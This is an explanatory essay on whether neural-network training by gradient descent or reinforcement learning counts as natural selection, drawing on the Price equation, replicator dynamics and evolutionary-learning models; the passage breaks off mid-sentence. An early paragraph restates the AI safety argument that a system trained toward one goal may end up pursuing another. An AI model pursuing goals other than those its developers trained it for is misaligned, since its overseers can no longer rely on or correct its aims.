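# Is gradient descent training a form of natural selection? Analogies between learning and evolution

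## What natural selection requires and what training does

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers usually start with random values and let a training procedure change them repeatedly, in small steps, so that the network scores better on some measure. Natural selection also works in small steps and without a plan, and over many generations it has produced eyes, wings and human brains. Some researchers have concluded that training is a kind of evolution, or close enough to one that biology can guide expectations about artificial intelligence (AI).

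The comparison matters because writers use it to predict how a trained network will behave in a new situation, which is hard to tell from the network's parameters. In one familiar AI safety argument, natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, yet people today use contraception and care about many other things. Similarly, a system that engineers train toward one goal may end up pursuing another.

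In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman likens training to the evolution of the human species, and a finished language model's learning from the text in front of it to the learning of a single person. This comparison makes it less surprising that a model trains on several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever reads, since evolution also drew on an enormous amount of experience to shape the brain a child is born with. Buckman finds the analogy useful for predicting where the field will go, though he calls it imperfect and expects something better to replace it.

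### One step of training

Engineers train most networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the program draws a small random batch of training examples and runs the network on them. It computes the loss, a single number that measures the network's error on the batch. Then it computes the gradient of the loss, written ∇L, which lists for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Finally it moves all the parameters at once, a short way against the gradient:

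θ' = θ − η∇L

Here θ is the parameters before the step and θ' is the parameters after it. The learning rate η is a small positive number that scales the step. Plain gradient descent uses the same formula but computes the gradient over all the training examples. Estimating the gradient from a batch takes less computation but is noisier.

A toy network with one parameter, θ, multiplies its input by θ. Its training batch has two examples, in which input 1 should give 3 and input 2 should give 6. If θ is 2, the network answers 2 and 4, and the average squared error is 2.5. The gradient is −5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the step moves θ from 2 to 2.5, and the loss falls to 0.625. The program used calculus to find the direction that reduces the loss before changing θ, rather than trying several values and keeping the best. An algorithm called backpropagation does this for billions of parameters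 in one sweep. An ordinary training run also has only one network at a time, since each update overwrites the old parameters.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right output but a person or a program can score an attempt. The model has a policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses among its possible outputs. In one step it produces several outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and the program shifts the parameters so that outputs with above-average reward become more probable. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right twice. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.5. The update pushes up the probability of the two right answers and pushes down that of the two wrong ones. In its simplest form the rule is

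θ' = θ + η × average of (r − r̄)∇log π(y)

where π(y) is the policy's probability of output y, r is the reward for that output, and r̄ is the average reward. The term ∇log π(y) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more probable. This is still a gradient step. But here the four answers exist before anyone scores them, which makes reinforcement learning look more like trial and error.

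### The conditions for natural selection

The most cited statement of what natural selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. First, individuals in a population differ from one another. Second, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates; that is, they differ in fitness, their expected contribution to the next generation. Third, parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

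These principles do not require genes or scarcity, both of which people associate with Darwin. Lewontin observed that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one strain divides faster than the other.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith found two faults in Lewontin's formulation. First, offspring have to inherit the trait, but fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer affects reproduction. Second, the formulation does not clearly rule out cases where individuals with some trait leave more offspring by accident. Godfrey-Smith therefore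 added a causal requirement, defining evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation among its members, where the variation causes different rates of reproduction and offspring inherit it.

A flask of bacteria illustrates these conditions. Suppose it holds a billion cells, and a hundred of them carry a mutation that alters the protein an antibiotic binds to. Someone adds enough of the drug to stop ordinary cells from dividing. The hundred mutants keep dividing because the drug cannot bind to their altered protein, and each passes the mutation to both of its daughter cells. If they divide every half hour, then after twelve hours they number about 1.7 billion and make up most of the cells in the flask.

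Without variation, the drug would have stopped the whole population. The heredity condition fails when bacteria survive an antibiotic, as some do, only because they happen to be dormant when it arrives. Their descendants are as vulnerable as the original population, so a second dose works about as well as the first and nothing has evolved. The causal condition fails if a technician moves a drop of the culture to a fresh flask with no antibiotic and the drop happens to contain an unusual number of mutants. The mutation becomes more common, but by accident, which biologists call genetic drift. Likewise, if the resistant cells also carry a harmless mutation that changes their color, the new color will spread along with the resistance. On Godfrey-Smith's account, resistance has evolved by natural selection but color has not, because color did nothing to help the cells divide.

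Natural selection does not require living cells either. Lewontin described experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules, which are far simpler than any organism, copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. Copying errors produced a mutant that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. At those rates, the mutant doubles 20.5 times and the original type ten times in 41 minutes with the inhibitor, so the ratio of mutant to original grows about 1,450-fold.

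In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) placed reproduction at the center of Darwinism because one cannot speak of heritability or fitness without knowing who is the parent of whom. He also distinguished paradigm cases from marginal ones, partly by how faithfully offspring inherit traits, how much success depends on an individual's own features, and how smoothly fitness changes as traits change. A process can therefore be more or less Darwinian, and one that fits the conditions badly may still count as a marginal case.

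### Blind variation

In the usual picture, the resistance mutation did not arise because the bacteria needed it. Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, gave the standard version of this idea, which is that a mutation's probability is not correlated with how much good or harm it would do. Variation of this kind is blind, but it need not be random in the sense that every change is equally likely. Some mutations are much more common than others, and they are still blind as long as they are not more common because they are useful.

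The phrase "blind variation and selective retention" goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who applied it in 1960 to creative thought, in which people produce ideas without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. Simonton (2022) writes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell never defined "blind" precisely or required variations to be random. Campbell later tried to replace the word with "unjustified", but the change did not catch on.

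Simonton proposed measuring sightedness, the opposite of blindness, as s = puv, where p is the initial probability that a person produces the idea, u is how useful the idea turns out to be, and v is how well the person knew its usefulness beforehand. Each variable ranges from 0 to 1. An idea that someone produces at once, knowing that it will work perfectly, scores 1. A lucky guess scores 0 however well it works, because v is 0. An educated guess falls in between, so sightedness on this measure is a matter of degree.

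Human guesses are not entirely blind. Stein and Lipton noted that an astronomer's new conjecture is usually about something astronomical, such as asteroids, and not about an unrelated subject. They explained this by saying that scientists rely on rules of thumb, most of which survived from earlier rounds of mostly blind trial and error. If they are right, a process with little guidance can produce guided variation.

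Godfrey-Smith held that natural selection can act on variation that is already biased toward improvement, though selection then explains less of the result. This seems right, although some authors make blind variation a fourth condition for natural selection. If drugs reliably induced the mutations that confer resistance to them, resistant cells would still outbreed the others, but whatever produced the mutations would explain most of the resistance. So the fact that SGD computes the direction of improvement in advance does not, on its own, show that training is not natural selection.

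### Selection in the broad sense

People also speak of selection where nothing reproduces. Stein and Lipton borrowed an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A swindler writes to a list of gamblers, telling half of them that a team will win next week and the other half that it will lose. He then drops everyone who received the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. If he starts with 1,024 names, after five weeks this filtering alone leaves 32 people who have seen him get five results right in a row. To them it looks like foresight, and they may well pay for the sixth prediction.

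This is selection in the broad sense, in which variants arise and some are kept more than others because of their effects, whether or not they reproduce. Natural selection is the narrower process in which the variants reproduce and their offspring inherit the differences. Even in the flask, the broad kind can occur without the narrow kind. If the antibiotic kills ordinary cells outright, the mutants' share of the population jumps before any cell divides. Godfrey-Smith called this culling and did not count it as natural selection, though he acknowledged that the boundary is not sharp.

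The broad sense covers so much that it risks explaining little. In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) sought a stricter account that would still cover biological evolution, the immune system and learning from reward. Their account requires replication, variation and interaction with the environment. Replication must alternate with interaction, so that how variants fare in the environment determines which of them replicate more.

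The immune system fits the requirements for natural selection fairly well. According to the theory of clonal selection, which Lewontin attributed to the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet, the body contains a great many types of cell, each making its own antibody. A foreign substance that matches one of these antibodies stimulates the cells making that antibody to multiply. So the cells vary, their environment favors some of them, and those cells copy themselves. This happens inside one organism, and its children do not inherit the resulting changes.

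Learning from reward, which psychologists call operant learning, is harder to describe as natural selection. A rat presses a lever, gets food, and presses the lever more often. Its behavior varies, the environment responds, and the lasting change is in the rat's nervous system. But a lever press has no offspring in any ordinary sense. There is replication here only if a later press counts as a copy of an earlier one, and it is not obvious when calling it a copy states a fact about learning and when it is only a manner of speaking. The same difficulty arises for reinforcement learning in machines, where an answer that earned a high reward becomes more likely to appear again.

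Hull and colleagues also described all three of their processes as extremely wasteful, and thought this waste was the main reason the processes could generate complexity and novelty. An SGD step has no comparable waste because it produces no competing networks to discard.

### Three questions behind the analogy

Someone who calls training analogous to natural selection may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

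If mathematics shows that training and natural selection obey the same equation, results proved about one would carry over to the other wherever the assumptions hold. But processes with different causes can obey the same equation. Heat spreading along a metal bar and ink spreading through still water do, although energy moves in one case and molecules in the other. Godfrey-Smith made a related point about the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to differential success and a part due to change in transmission. The equation holds equally well when the success was luck. He concluded that the causal requirement in natural selection is best stated in words, because existing formulas do not capture it.

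Whether training and natural selection are the same kind of causal process depends on what varies in a training run, what reproduces, what offspring inherit, and whether the variation causes the differences in reproduction. By this test, the bacteria and the RNA molecules undergo the same kind of process, even though they are made of very different things.

**Do they yield similar products?** People who worry about AI mostly want to know this, and it is the hardest of the three questions to answer from the other two. Natural selection produced both oak trees and wolves, so even if training were natural selection in the full sense, trained systems might resemble neither people nor animals. Nor can we safely infer from similar products that similar processes made them. Darwin showed how a process with no maker could produce the eye. The old argument from design, as Stein and Lipton recounted,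 had held that an eye must have had a maker because it is as intricate and well fitted to its job as a watch.

Buckman appeals to all three kinds of likeness. He notes that evolution and gradient descent are both "locally greedy", meaning that each takes whatever small step brings an immediate improvement, and that both can lose old abilities while gaining new ones. He compares slow evolution followed by learning within a lifetime to slow training followed by use. He also mentions that large language models have more parameters than the size of the human genome would suggest, and that a model at the start of a conversation can already do far more than a newborn. These mismatches are reasons to doubt that the products are alike, but they don't affect whether the equations match.

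## Equations that natural selection and training share

The claim that training and natural selection obey the same equation is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can write down the equations and compare them. The comparison usually starts with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and which holds for any population.

### The Price equation

Suppose type i makes up a share qᵢ of a population and has the trait value θᵢ. Its relative fitness wᵢ is its fitness divided by the population's average, so its share of the next generation is wᵢqᵢ. If its offspring differ from it by Δθᵢ on average, the new average trait is the sum of wᵢqᵢ(θᵢ + Δθᵢ) over all types. Subtracting the old average, which is the sum of qᵢθᵢ, gives

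Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

The bar and E both stand for population averages. The covariance Cov(w, θ) is the average of w times θ minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when types with larger trait values leave more offspring. E(wΔθ) is the average difference in trait value between offspring and parents, with each parent weighted by its relative fitness.

Suppose three equally common types have traits 1, 2 and 3, and fitness equals the trait. Average fitness is 2, so the relative fitnesses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the types' shares change from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If offspring match their parents, the average trait rises from 2 to 2.333. If every offspring's trait were instead 0.1 below its parent's, E(wΔθ) would be −0.1 and the average would rise only to 2.233.

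The covariance between fitness and the trait equals the trait's variance times the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness plotted against the trait. Here the variance is 2/3 and the slope of relative fitness is 1/2, which gives the rise of 1/3. One step of gradient descent produces the same rise. Suppose a single network has θ = 2, its fitness equals θ, and its loss is minus the logarithm of fitness. The logarithm of θ has slope 1/θ, or 1/2 at this point, so a learning rate of 2/3 moves the parameter from 2 to about 2.333.

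The match is exact in this example because fitness increases linearly with the trait. If fitness were the square of the trait, selection would raise the average trait by 0.571, while the gradient step would raise it by 0.667. With traits of 1.9, 2 and 2.1, and the learning rate again set to the variance, selection raises the average by 0.00666 and the gradient step by 0.00667. A gradient step therefore approximates selection well when the variants are close together.

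The Price equation holds even when success is a matter of luck, so fitting it does not show that a process is natural selection. The equation is an identity because it defines a type's relative fitness as its new share divided by its old one, as Frank explains in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). Suppose three puddles of equal size lie 1, 2 and 3 meters from a sunny wall, and by evening they hold 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of the remaining water. The water's average distance from the wall has risen from 2 meters to 2.333. The Price equation describes this change exactly, with fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, even though puddles do not reproduce.

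### From a population to one network

The biologist Russell Lande worked out a version for several traits at once in the 1970s. If the traits follow a bell curve and offspring resemble their parents on average, then

Δθ̄ = G∇log W̄

W̄ is the population's average fitness, and G is a table of the heritable variances and covariances of the traits. Suppose wing length and leg length in some bird each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. Selection favors longer wings with a gradient of 0.1, and leg length does not affect fitness. Wings then lengthen by 0.1 and legs by 0.05, because long-winged birds tend to have long legs. Gradient descent replaces G with a single learning rate η for every parameter and no covariances, so it would not change leg length.

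Frank fits these cases and many others into one formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance. The metric M stretches or shrinks the step in each direction. The bias b covers changes that the current slope does not cause, and ξ is noise with an average of zero. Adam, a popular refinement of SGD, fits the equation too. It takes smaller steps for parameters whose recent gradients have been large, and its momentum keeps it moving partly in the direction of its past steps.

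| Process | Metric M | Bias b | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariances of the traits | Differences between parents and offspring | Genetic drift |
| Gradient descent | Learning rate | None | None |
| SGD | Learning rate | None | Random choice of batch |
| Adam | Learning rate, adjusted for each parameter | Momentum | Random choice of batch |

The formula describes a population, but an ordinary training run has only one network. Frank connects them in two steps. First, as the variants cluster more closely around their average, the best-fitting slope of fitness approaches the gradient at that average. Second, once M, f, b and ξ are known, the shares of the different types add no further information about where the average will move, so the formula works equally well if an engineer chooses M.

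The mathematics is sound, but M means something different in natural selection than in gradient descent. In a population, M describes which variants exist, and selection cannot change a trait that does not vary, whereas gradient descent does not need any variants to exist.

When the Price equation is applied literally to a training run, the population is a single network. Its share is 1 before and after the step, so its relative fitness is 1 and the covariance term, which represents selection, is zero. The whole update falls under E(wΔθ), the term for differences between parent and offspring. In biological terms, the update looks like a very well-aimed mutation.

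Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's formula classifies algorithms but doesn't identify which evolutionary mechanism could produce them. It also leaves the noise unexplained, although drift in a real population has definite causes and a definite size. A stronger claim of equivalence would have to derive the training rule from mutation and reproduction.

### Mutation and selection as a gradient step

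Online, AI researchers have debated a proof that tries to do this. It starts with one parent whose genome is a list of numbers. The parent divides into an exact copy and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The proof assumes that the fitness function never changes, that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and that a larger fitness advantage never lowers the chance of becoming the next parent.

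Mutations that increase fitness survive more often, even though nothing computes a gradient. Suppose a mutation changes one gene by +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, and 51% of the surviving mutations are upward. The average surviving mutation is then +0.0002. For another gene whose effect on fitness is half as steep, the bias is half as large and the average is +0.0001. The average step follows the gradient because its size in each direction is proportional to the slope in that direction. The result extends to larger populations that mix their genes, provided that every mutation eventually either spreads to everyone or dies out.

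A critic replied that the proof falls well short of showing equivalence with SGD, partly because the noise differs. SGD's noise comes from the choice of examples, so if two parameters' gradients rise and fall together across the examples, the noise moves both parameters together. The random mutations in the proof move them independently.

The critic also objected that the size of the step depends on the gradient in a way that SGD's learning rate does not. How much this matters depends on the rule for survival. If the fitter of the two always wins, the average step is the same length on gentle and steep slopes, unlike in gradient descent. If the chance of survival rises smoothly with the advantage and mutations are small enough, the average step grows in proportion to the gradient, as it does in gradient descent.

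The most serious objection is that the result follows from symmetry alone. When mutations are equally likely in every direction, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step must follow it. Almost any method that tries small random changes and prefers the better ones would also follow the gradient on average.

The proof's author answered that changing environments could produce correlated noise in evolution too, but conceded that he had not shown the noise to be equivalent and had paid little attention to step size. He now places his models within a broad family of noisy gradient methods and agrees that calling them SGD without qualification might be misleading. He also accepts that the models are far from real natural selection, in which fitness often depends on what others in the population are doing. The proof still supports the modest claim that blind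 mutation plus selection can climb a slope in the gradient's direction without anyone calculating the gradient.

### SGD as the history of a lineage

As Grimmer recounts, Whitelam and colleagues showed in 2021 that randomly mutating a network's parameters approximates gradient descent with added noise, if a rule from statistical physics determines which mutations are kept. In 2023, Kucharavy and colleagues derived stochastic gradient descent as a limiting case of a population-genetic model.

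In Grimmer's own model, the population reproduces asexually, each genome is a list of continuous numbers, and mutation adds bell-curve noise of equal size in every direction. Log fitness corresponds to the negative of the loss, so a genome whose loss is lower by 1 leaves about 2.7 times as many offspring. Each generation lives in a slightly different environment, which is the equivalent of a new batch of training examples.

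Following the whole population would take too much computation, so Grimmer follows one small cluster of similar genomes. Selection moves the cluster's average genome by its variance times the gradient of log fitness. This is the SGD update, with the variance as the learning rate. Mutation meanwhile widens the cluster in every generation. To keep it small, the modeler picks a narrower cluster inside it at random and follows that one, which shifts the average genome by a random amount. Grimmer identifies this shift with genetic drift. For the variances to add up,

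noise variance = mutation variance − (next learning rate − current learning rate)

If the mutation variance is 0.001 and the learning rate falls from 0.010 to 0.008, the program must add noise with a variance of 0.003 to every parameter at that step. The learning rate cannot rise by more than 0.001 per step, because noise cannot have a negative variance. If the learning rate is constant, SGD without added noise satisfies the formula only when the mutation variance is zero.

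An SGD run with this noise tracks one lineage of the model population if several further assumptions hold. A genome's fitness must not depend on how common other genomes are. Log fitness must be close to quadratic across the width of the cluster, and the cluster must be narrow compared with the scale on which the fitness curve bends. After the start, the modeler must also set each learning rate without using the gradient at the current point.

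Adam breaks these rules. Its momentum keeps the parameters moving even where the gradient is zero, whereas a population of equally fit genomes can move only by drift. Grimmer replaces the momentum with a term that widens the cluster along the direction of past progress. This strengthens selection in that direction but has no effect when the current gradient is zero. He also adjusts the step sizes using only earlier gradients. On a standard test problem shaped like a narrow, curving ridge, the altered Adam still reached the peak, while plain gradient steps with noise mostly wandered.

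*Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (Harper and Safyan, 2020) interprets momentum as memory that passes between generations, for example through culture or chemical marks on DNA. In the paper's continuous model, a momentum setting of 0.9 makes a population approach its stable state ten times as fast. Whether Adam must be modified to fit the analogy with evolution therefore depends partly on what counts as inheritance.

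Grimmer calls the modified runs faithful simulations of Darwinian evolution. A simulation of a process need not be an instance of it. A simulated storm, for example, produces no actual rain. Evolution is a harder case than weather because some programs do copy themselves with errors and compete for computing time, which makes them good candidates for actual natural selection. In an SGD run, however, the program stores the average of a supposed cluster of genomes and never creates the genomes themselves.

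In Grimmer's limiting case, the modeler shrinks the cluster to a single genome at every step. The learning rate is then zero, so the gradient has no effect and the parameters follow a random walk. This still counts as a faithful simulation of one lineage, because selection enters only when someone combines many lineages and gives more weight to those that reproduced more. A single training run never reaches that stage, so passing Grimmer's test cannot show that selection occurs within the run.

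### Reinforcement learning and the replicator equation

Reinforcement learning looks more promising, because a policy already resembles a population: each output has a probability, as each type in a population has a share. Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how such shares change:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Here pᵢ is the share of type i or the probability of output i, rᵢ is its fitness or reward, and r̄ is the average. Suppose a model chooses among three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which earn rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.1, so the probabilities change at rates of −0.05, −0.04 and +0.09.

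Some simple learning rules follow this equation when their steps are very small. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin for this result. In the learning rule that theorem covers, each reward shifts probability from all the other actions to the one that earned it.

A neural network usually gives each output a score instead, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Ordinary policy gradient, described earlier, changes the scores at the rates pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), which are again −0.05, −0.04 and +0.09. Each probability then changes at pᵢ times the difference between its score's rate and the probability-weighted average rate, −0.032. The resulting rates are −0.009, −0.0032 and +0.0122.

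The rewarded output now gains probability about seven times more slowly than under the replicator equation, because its low probability reduces its gain twice. If it started at 0.01, and the other two outputs kept the same ratio to each other, it would gain about 67 times more slowly.

A variant called natural policy gradient closes this gap. It measures the length of a step by how much the probabilities change, so it moves the scores at the rates rᵢ − r̄, here −0.1, −0.1 and +0.9. This restores the replicator rates exactly, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also points out. But the replicator equation is not always a form of gradient ascent. Harper and Safyan give the example of a population playing rock-paper-scissors, where each type's fitness depends on how common the others are. The shares can cycle forever, which cannot happen in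 a system that steadily descends a fixed loss.

The extra factor of pᵢ can make policy gradient slow to adapt. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues studied this in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), using a game in which a player tries to match an opponent's coin. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. Policy gradient reacted slowly to the switch because it had already made tails very improbable. When the game included a third action that always lost, policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The shortfall stayed constant with a method equivalent to a step-by-step version of the replicator equation.

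Hennes and colleagues then changed one line of the policy gradient algorithm so that it skips the softmax when computing the gradient. In two simplified forms of poker and a bidding game, with the rewards reversed at intervals, neural networks that used the new rule approached optimal play faster and ended closer to it. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) identified a drawback of the change. A program that learns from sampled outputs must divide by each output's probability to correct for how often it appears. In ordinary policy gradient this division cancels the extra pᵢ, but the new rule lacks that factor, so a rare output produces a very large update when it does appear.

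Training departs further from the replicator equation when scores share parameters. The calculations above assume that each score can change independently, but in a network one parameter affects many scores. Suppose one parameter raises the scores of the second and third outputs together, and another controls the first. Ordinary policy gradient then changes the three probabilities at rates of −0.025, +0.02 and +0.005. The second output gains probability four times as fast as the third, even though only the third was rewarded. Under the replicator equation, a type with below-average fitness always shrinks as a share of the population. The method of Hennes and colleagues does not prevent this discrepancy, because it still uses the ordinary gradient through the rest of the network.

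In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to language models by analyzing GRPO, a form of policy gradient that divides each answer's advantage over the average reward by the standard deviation of the rewards. They liken GRPO to natural selection, but their equation contains the square of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a wrong answer, while the replicator equation contains p(1 − p) only once. Dividing by the standard deviation offsets only part of this difference.

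The difference also affects which answers survive. If two kinds of correct answer earn the same reward, the replicator equation keeps their ratio constant, but in the model that Rad and colleagues analyze, the kind that started out more probable takes over.

They tested one prediction by training a small language model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the grades. Accuracy rose when the grader passed correct programs more often than incorrect ones, and fell when it passed incorrect ones more often. This agrees with their equation, but any method that reinforces rewarded answers should behave the same way, so the experiment is weak evidence for a specific link to natural selection.

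Their model also implies that training cannot create a kind of answer whose initial probability is zero. The replicator equation has the same limit, since it includes no mutation. A real network is less constrained because softmax gives every output a nonzero probability, and shared parameters can make an answer more likely before the model has ever produced it.

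## Theories that describe evolution as learning

Two groups of researchers have argued that evolution learns, meaning that it gets better at some task with experience. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that training is natural selection, because evolution and training could be different kinds of learning.

*How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) proposed that learning theory might solve three puzzles in biology: how populations become better at evolving, how ecosystems become organized, and how separate organisms merge into new kinds of individual. The proposal is an opinion based on then recent results that formally link evolution to learning.

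### How selection links traits

Many genes switch other genes on or off, so a mutation can change how strongly two traits are linked. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) gives the example of limb length. If each leg varies independently, a taller animal needs several mutations, and the animals in between may walk badly. If the legs vary together, one mutation can produce a taller animal that still walks well.

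Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, argue that selection changes such links the way Hebbian learning changes a neural network. Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between two units when both are active at the same time.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that an animal develops according to

adult trait 1 = g₁ + b × g₂

Here g₁ and g₂ are the direct effects of its genes on traits 1 and 2, and b is the strength of the link from trait 2 to trait 1. Let s₁ be +1 if the environment favors a high value of trait 1 and −1 if it favors a low one, and define s₂ likewise for trait 2. If fitness rises in proportion to s₁ times the adult value of trait 1, a small increase in b changes fitness in proportion to s₁g₂. If direct effects also evolve faster than links, g₂ soon has the same sign as s₂, and selection then pushes b in the direction of s₁s₂. Hebb's rule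 has the same form, since it changes a connection in proportion to the product of the two units' activities.

If some environments favor long front and hind legs and others favor short ones, the product is +1 in both cases and the link grows. If the environment always favors long front legs but alternates between favoring long and short hind legs, the product alternates between +1 and −1 and its effects on the link cancel out.

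In a larger network, such links can store several whole patterns at once. Watson and his colleagues found that simulated gene networks could again produce several body forms that selection had favored in the past, as well as new combinations of their parts.

### A simulation of evolution that generalizes

Natural selection cannot favor a trait for its future usefulness. Training a network likewise cannot draw on future examples, but the trained network often does well on them because they share some structure with its training data. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) tests whether evolution can generalize in the same way.

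Kouvaris and colleagues simulated a gene network whose adult forms stand for insects with four parts, such as wings and antennae, each in one of two states, which allows 16 combinations. They chose eight as the family the network should evolve to produce and set aside the other eight, their exact opposites. The environment favored three members of the family in turn, switching every 20,000 generations. After 150 rounds, or nine million generations, they fixed the links between genes, started development from 5,000 random states, and counted the forms that appeared.

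The network mostly produced the three forms that selection had favored. Its match to the whole family of forms improved at first, then worsened while its match to those three kept improving. Engineers call this overfitting, where a model memorizes the details of its training examples at the expense of the pattern behind them.

Kouvaris and colleagues then tried standard remedies for overfitting. Adding random noise to the favored forms delayed overfitting but did not prevent it, and the mismatch with the full family never fell below 0.34. A fitness penalty on the square of each link's strength kept the mismatch from growing again. A penalty on the strength itself worked much better, because it keeps pushing weak links toward zero, whereas a squared penalty hardly affects them. With this penalty, the mismatch fell to zero and the network produced all eight forms, five of which selection had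 never favored. The network also adapted faster when the environment changed.

The speed of environmental change also affected the result, much as the learning rate does in training. When the favored form changed every two generations, evolution produced a compromise that matched none of the three. When it changed every four million generations, the network learned only the first.

These results are good evidence that learning theory can make useful predictions about evolution, since engineers already knew the remedies. They are weaker evidence about wild populations, partly because the insects consisted of interchangeable parts, which suits a network with few links. Kouvaris and colleagues also reported results for the noise and cost levels that best matched the full family, including forms that selection had never favored. Natural selection cannot tune those levels to match forms it has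 never favored. The tuning matters because a cost setting of 0.22 worked perfectly, while at 0.4 the network learned nothing.

The program also held a single genotype instead of a population. It mutated this genotype at random and kept the mutant only if it was fitter. This simplification is reasonable when each mutation either spreads through the whole population or disappears before the next one arises. SGD also stores a single current version, but it does not create a variant and compare it with its parent.

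### Ecosystems and new individuals

Watson and colleagues argue that ecosystems can learn even though selection does not act on them as wholes. Selection can reward a whole gene network because the network belongs to an organism that reproduces, but an ecosystem does not reproduce. It can learn because each species evolves in ways that change its relations with the others. Two species that are often abundant at the same time compete heavily, so individuals of either species gain by competing less, for example by eating different seeds. The resulting changes in the links between species follow Hebb's rule. In simulations, ecosystems stored several past combinations of abundant species and later returned to them.

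In some of these models, the total welfare of the community also rose. When a system consists of many interactions between pairs, its better stable states can usually be reached from more starting points. The system therefore reaches them more often, and Hebbian change reinforces frequent states. The rise in welfare is a side effect of selection on individuals, and such selection can also make a community worse off.

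The third application concerns events such as the origin of complex cells. The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, once lived on their own, but mitochondria now reproduce only inside larger cells. Watson and his colleagues suggest that when two organisms often reproduce together, each may benefit from traits that tie their reproduction more closely, and the two may eventually form a single unit of selection. They compare this to training a deep network one layer at a time, with each new layer building on patterns the layer below has found. This comparison is looser than the other two, and they described their work on it as preliminary.

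Szathmáry (2021) wrote in *How ecosystems and gene regulatory networks can learn?* that learning is "partly" the best way to understand how ecosystems and gene networks evolve.

### Whether mutation learns too

In the models above, mutation is blind and all the learning comes from selection. Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016), in *Evolution and Learning*, responded to Watson and Szathmáry by proposing a different link to Hebbian learning, in which genes that cells use together tend to fuse together. Genes that work together often share control sequences in their DNA. The cells that give rise to eggs and sperm also contain these sequences, which could make the genes more likely to fuse there without any signal from the rest of the body.

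This could explain why the same fusions recur in evolution and in cancer. Bolotin, Melamed and Livnat point out in *Genes that are Used Together are More Likely to be Fused Together* that a repeated fusion is harder to explain than a repeated change to a single letter of DNA, because it can require the DNA to break in a similar arrangement of places each time. But part of the pattern could also arise if genes fuse regardless of how cells use them and selection preserves the useful fusions.

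Livnat's broader account, in *Simplification, innateness, and the absorption of meaning from context* (2016), connects evolution to learning through natural selection acting on mutations that are not accidental. If mutations reflect how genes work together, they are somewhat more like gradient steps than in the standard view. Evolution would then resemble training more closely, but training would still lack reproduction.

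### Learning without natural selection

Watson's own work includes an example of learning that is not natural selection. The system is a set of masses joined by springs that weaken slightly under strain. If outside forces repeatedly pull the masses into certain arrangements, the springs gradually give way so that those arrangements become easier to reach again. The system changes its connections in response to experience, as a Hebbian network does, but without the reproduction that natural selection requires.

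*Natural induction* (2024), by Buckley, Lewens and colleagues including Watson, named this process and presented it as a source of adaptation separate from natural selection. According to *Evolution by natural induction* (2025), it can store several patterns, generalize from them, and solve difficult problems with many conflicting constraints. The process needs only a network that is disturbed occasionally and whose connections yield a little under stress. On this view, learning is the wider category, and a neural network can learn without being Darwinian.

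### Evolution as descent on a loss

In *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*, Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022) treat life, and possibly the whole universe, as a learning system and model it with the mathematics of neural networks.

Their theory rests on seven principles. An evolving system

1. lowers some loss;
2. contains variables that change at different speeds;
3. has wide gaps between those speeds;
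4. allows a statistical description of its fast variables in terms of its slow ones;
5. can take in helpful variables and exclude harmful ones;
6. can copy and eliminate the units that process information; and
7. passes information from fast variables to slow ones when it learns, and from slow to fast when it predicts.

The fast variables, x, describe the current state of an organism and its environment and correspond to the activity of a network's units. The slow variables, q, determine how the organism responds and correspond to the network's parameters. If a bacterium's food changes from glucose to galactose, the cell switches on different genes within minutes or hours, but a mutation usually takes many generations to spread. On that longer timescale, q represents the part of the genome that varies.

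Vanchurin and colleagues assume that the slow variables follow gradient descent:

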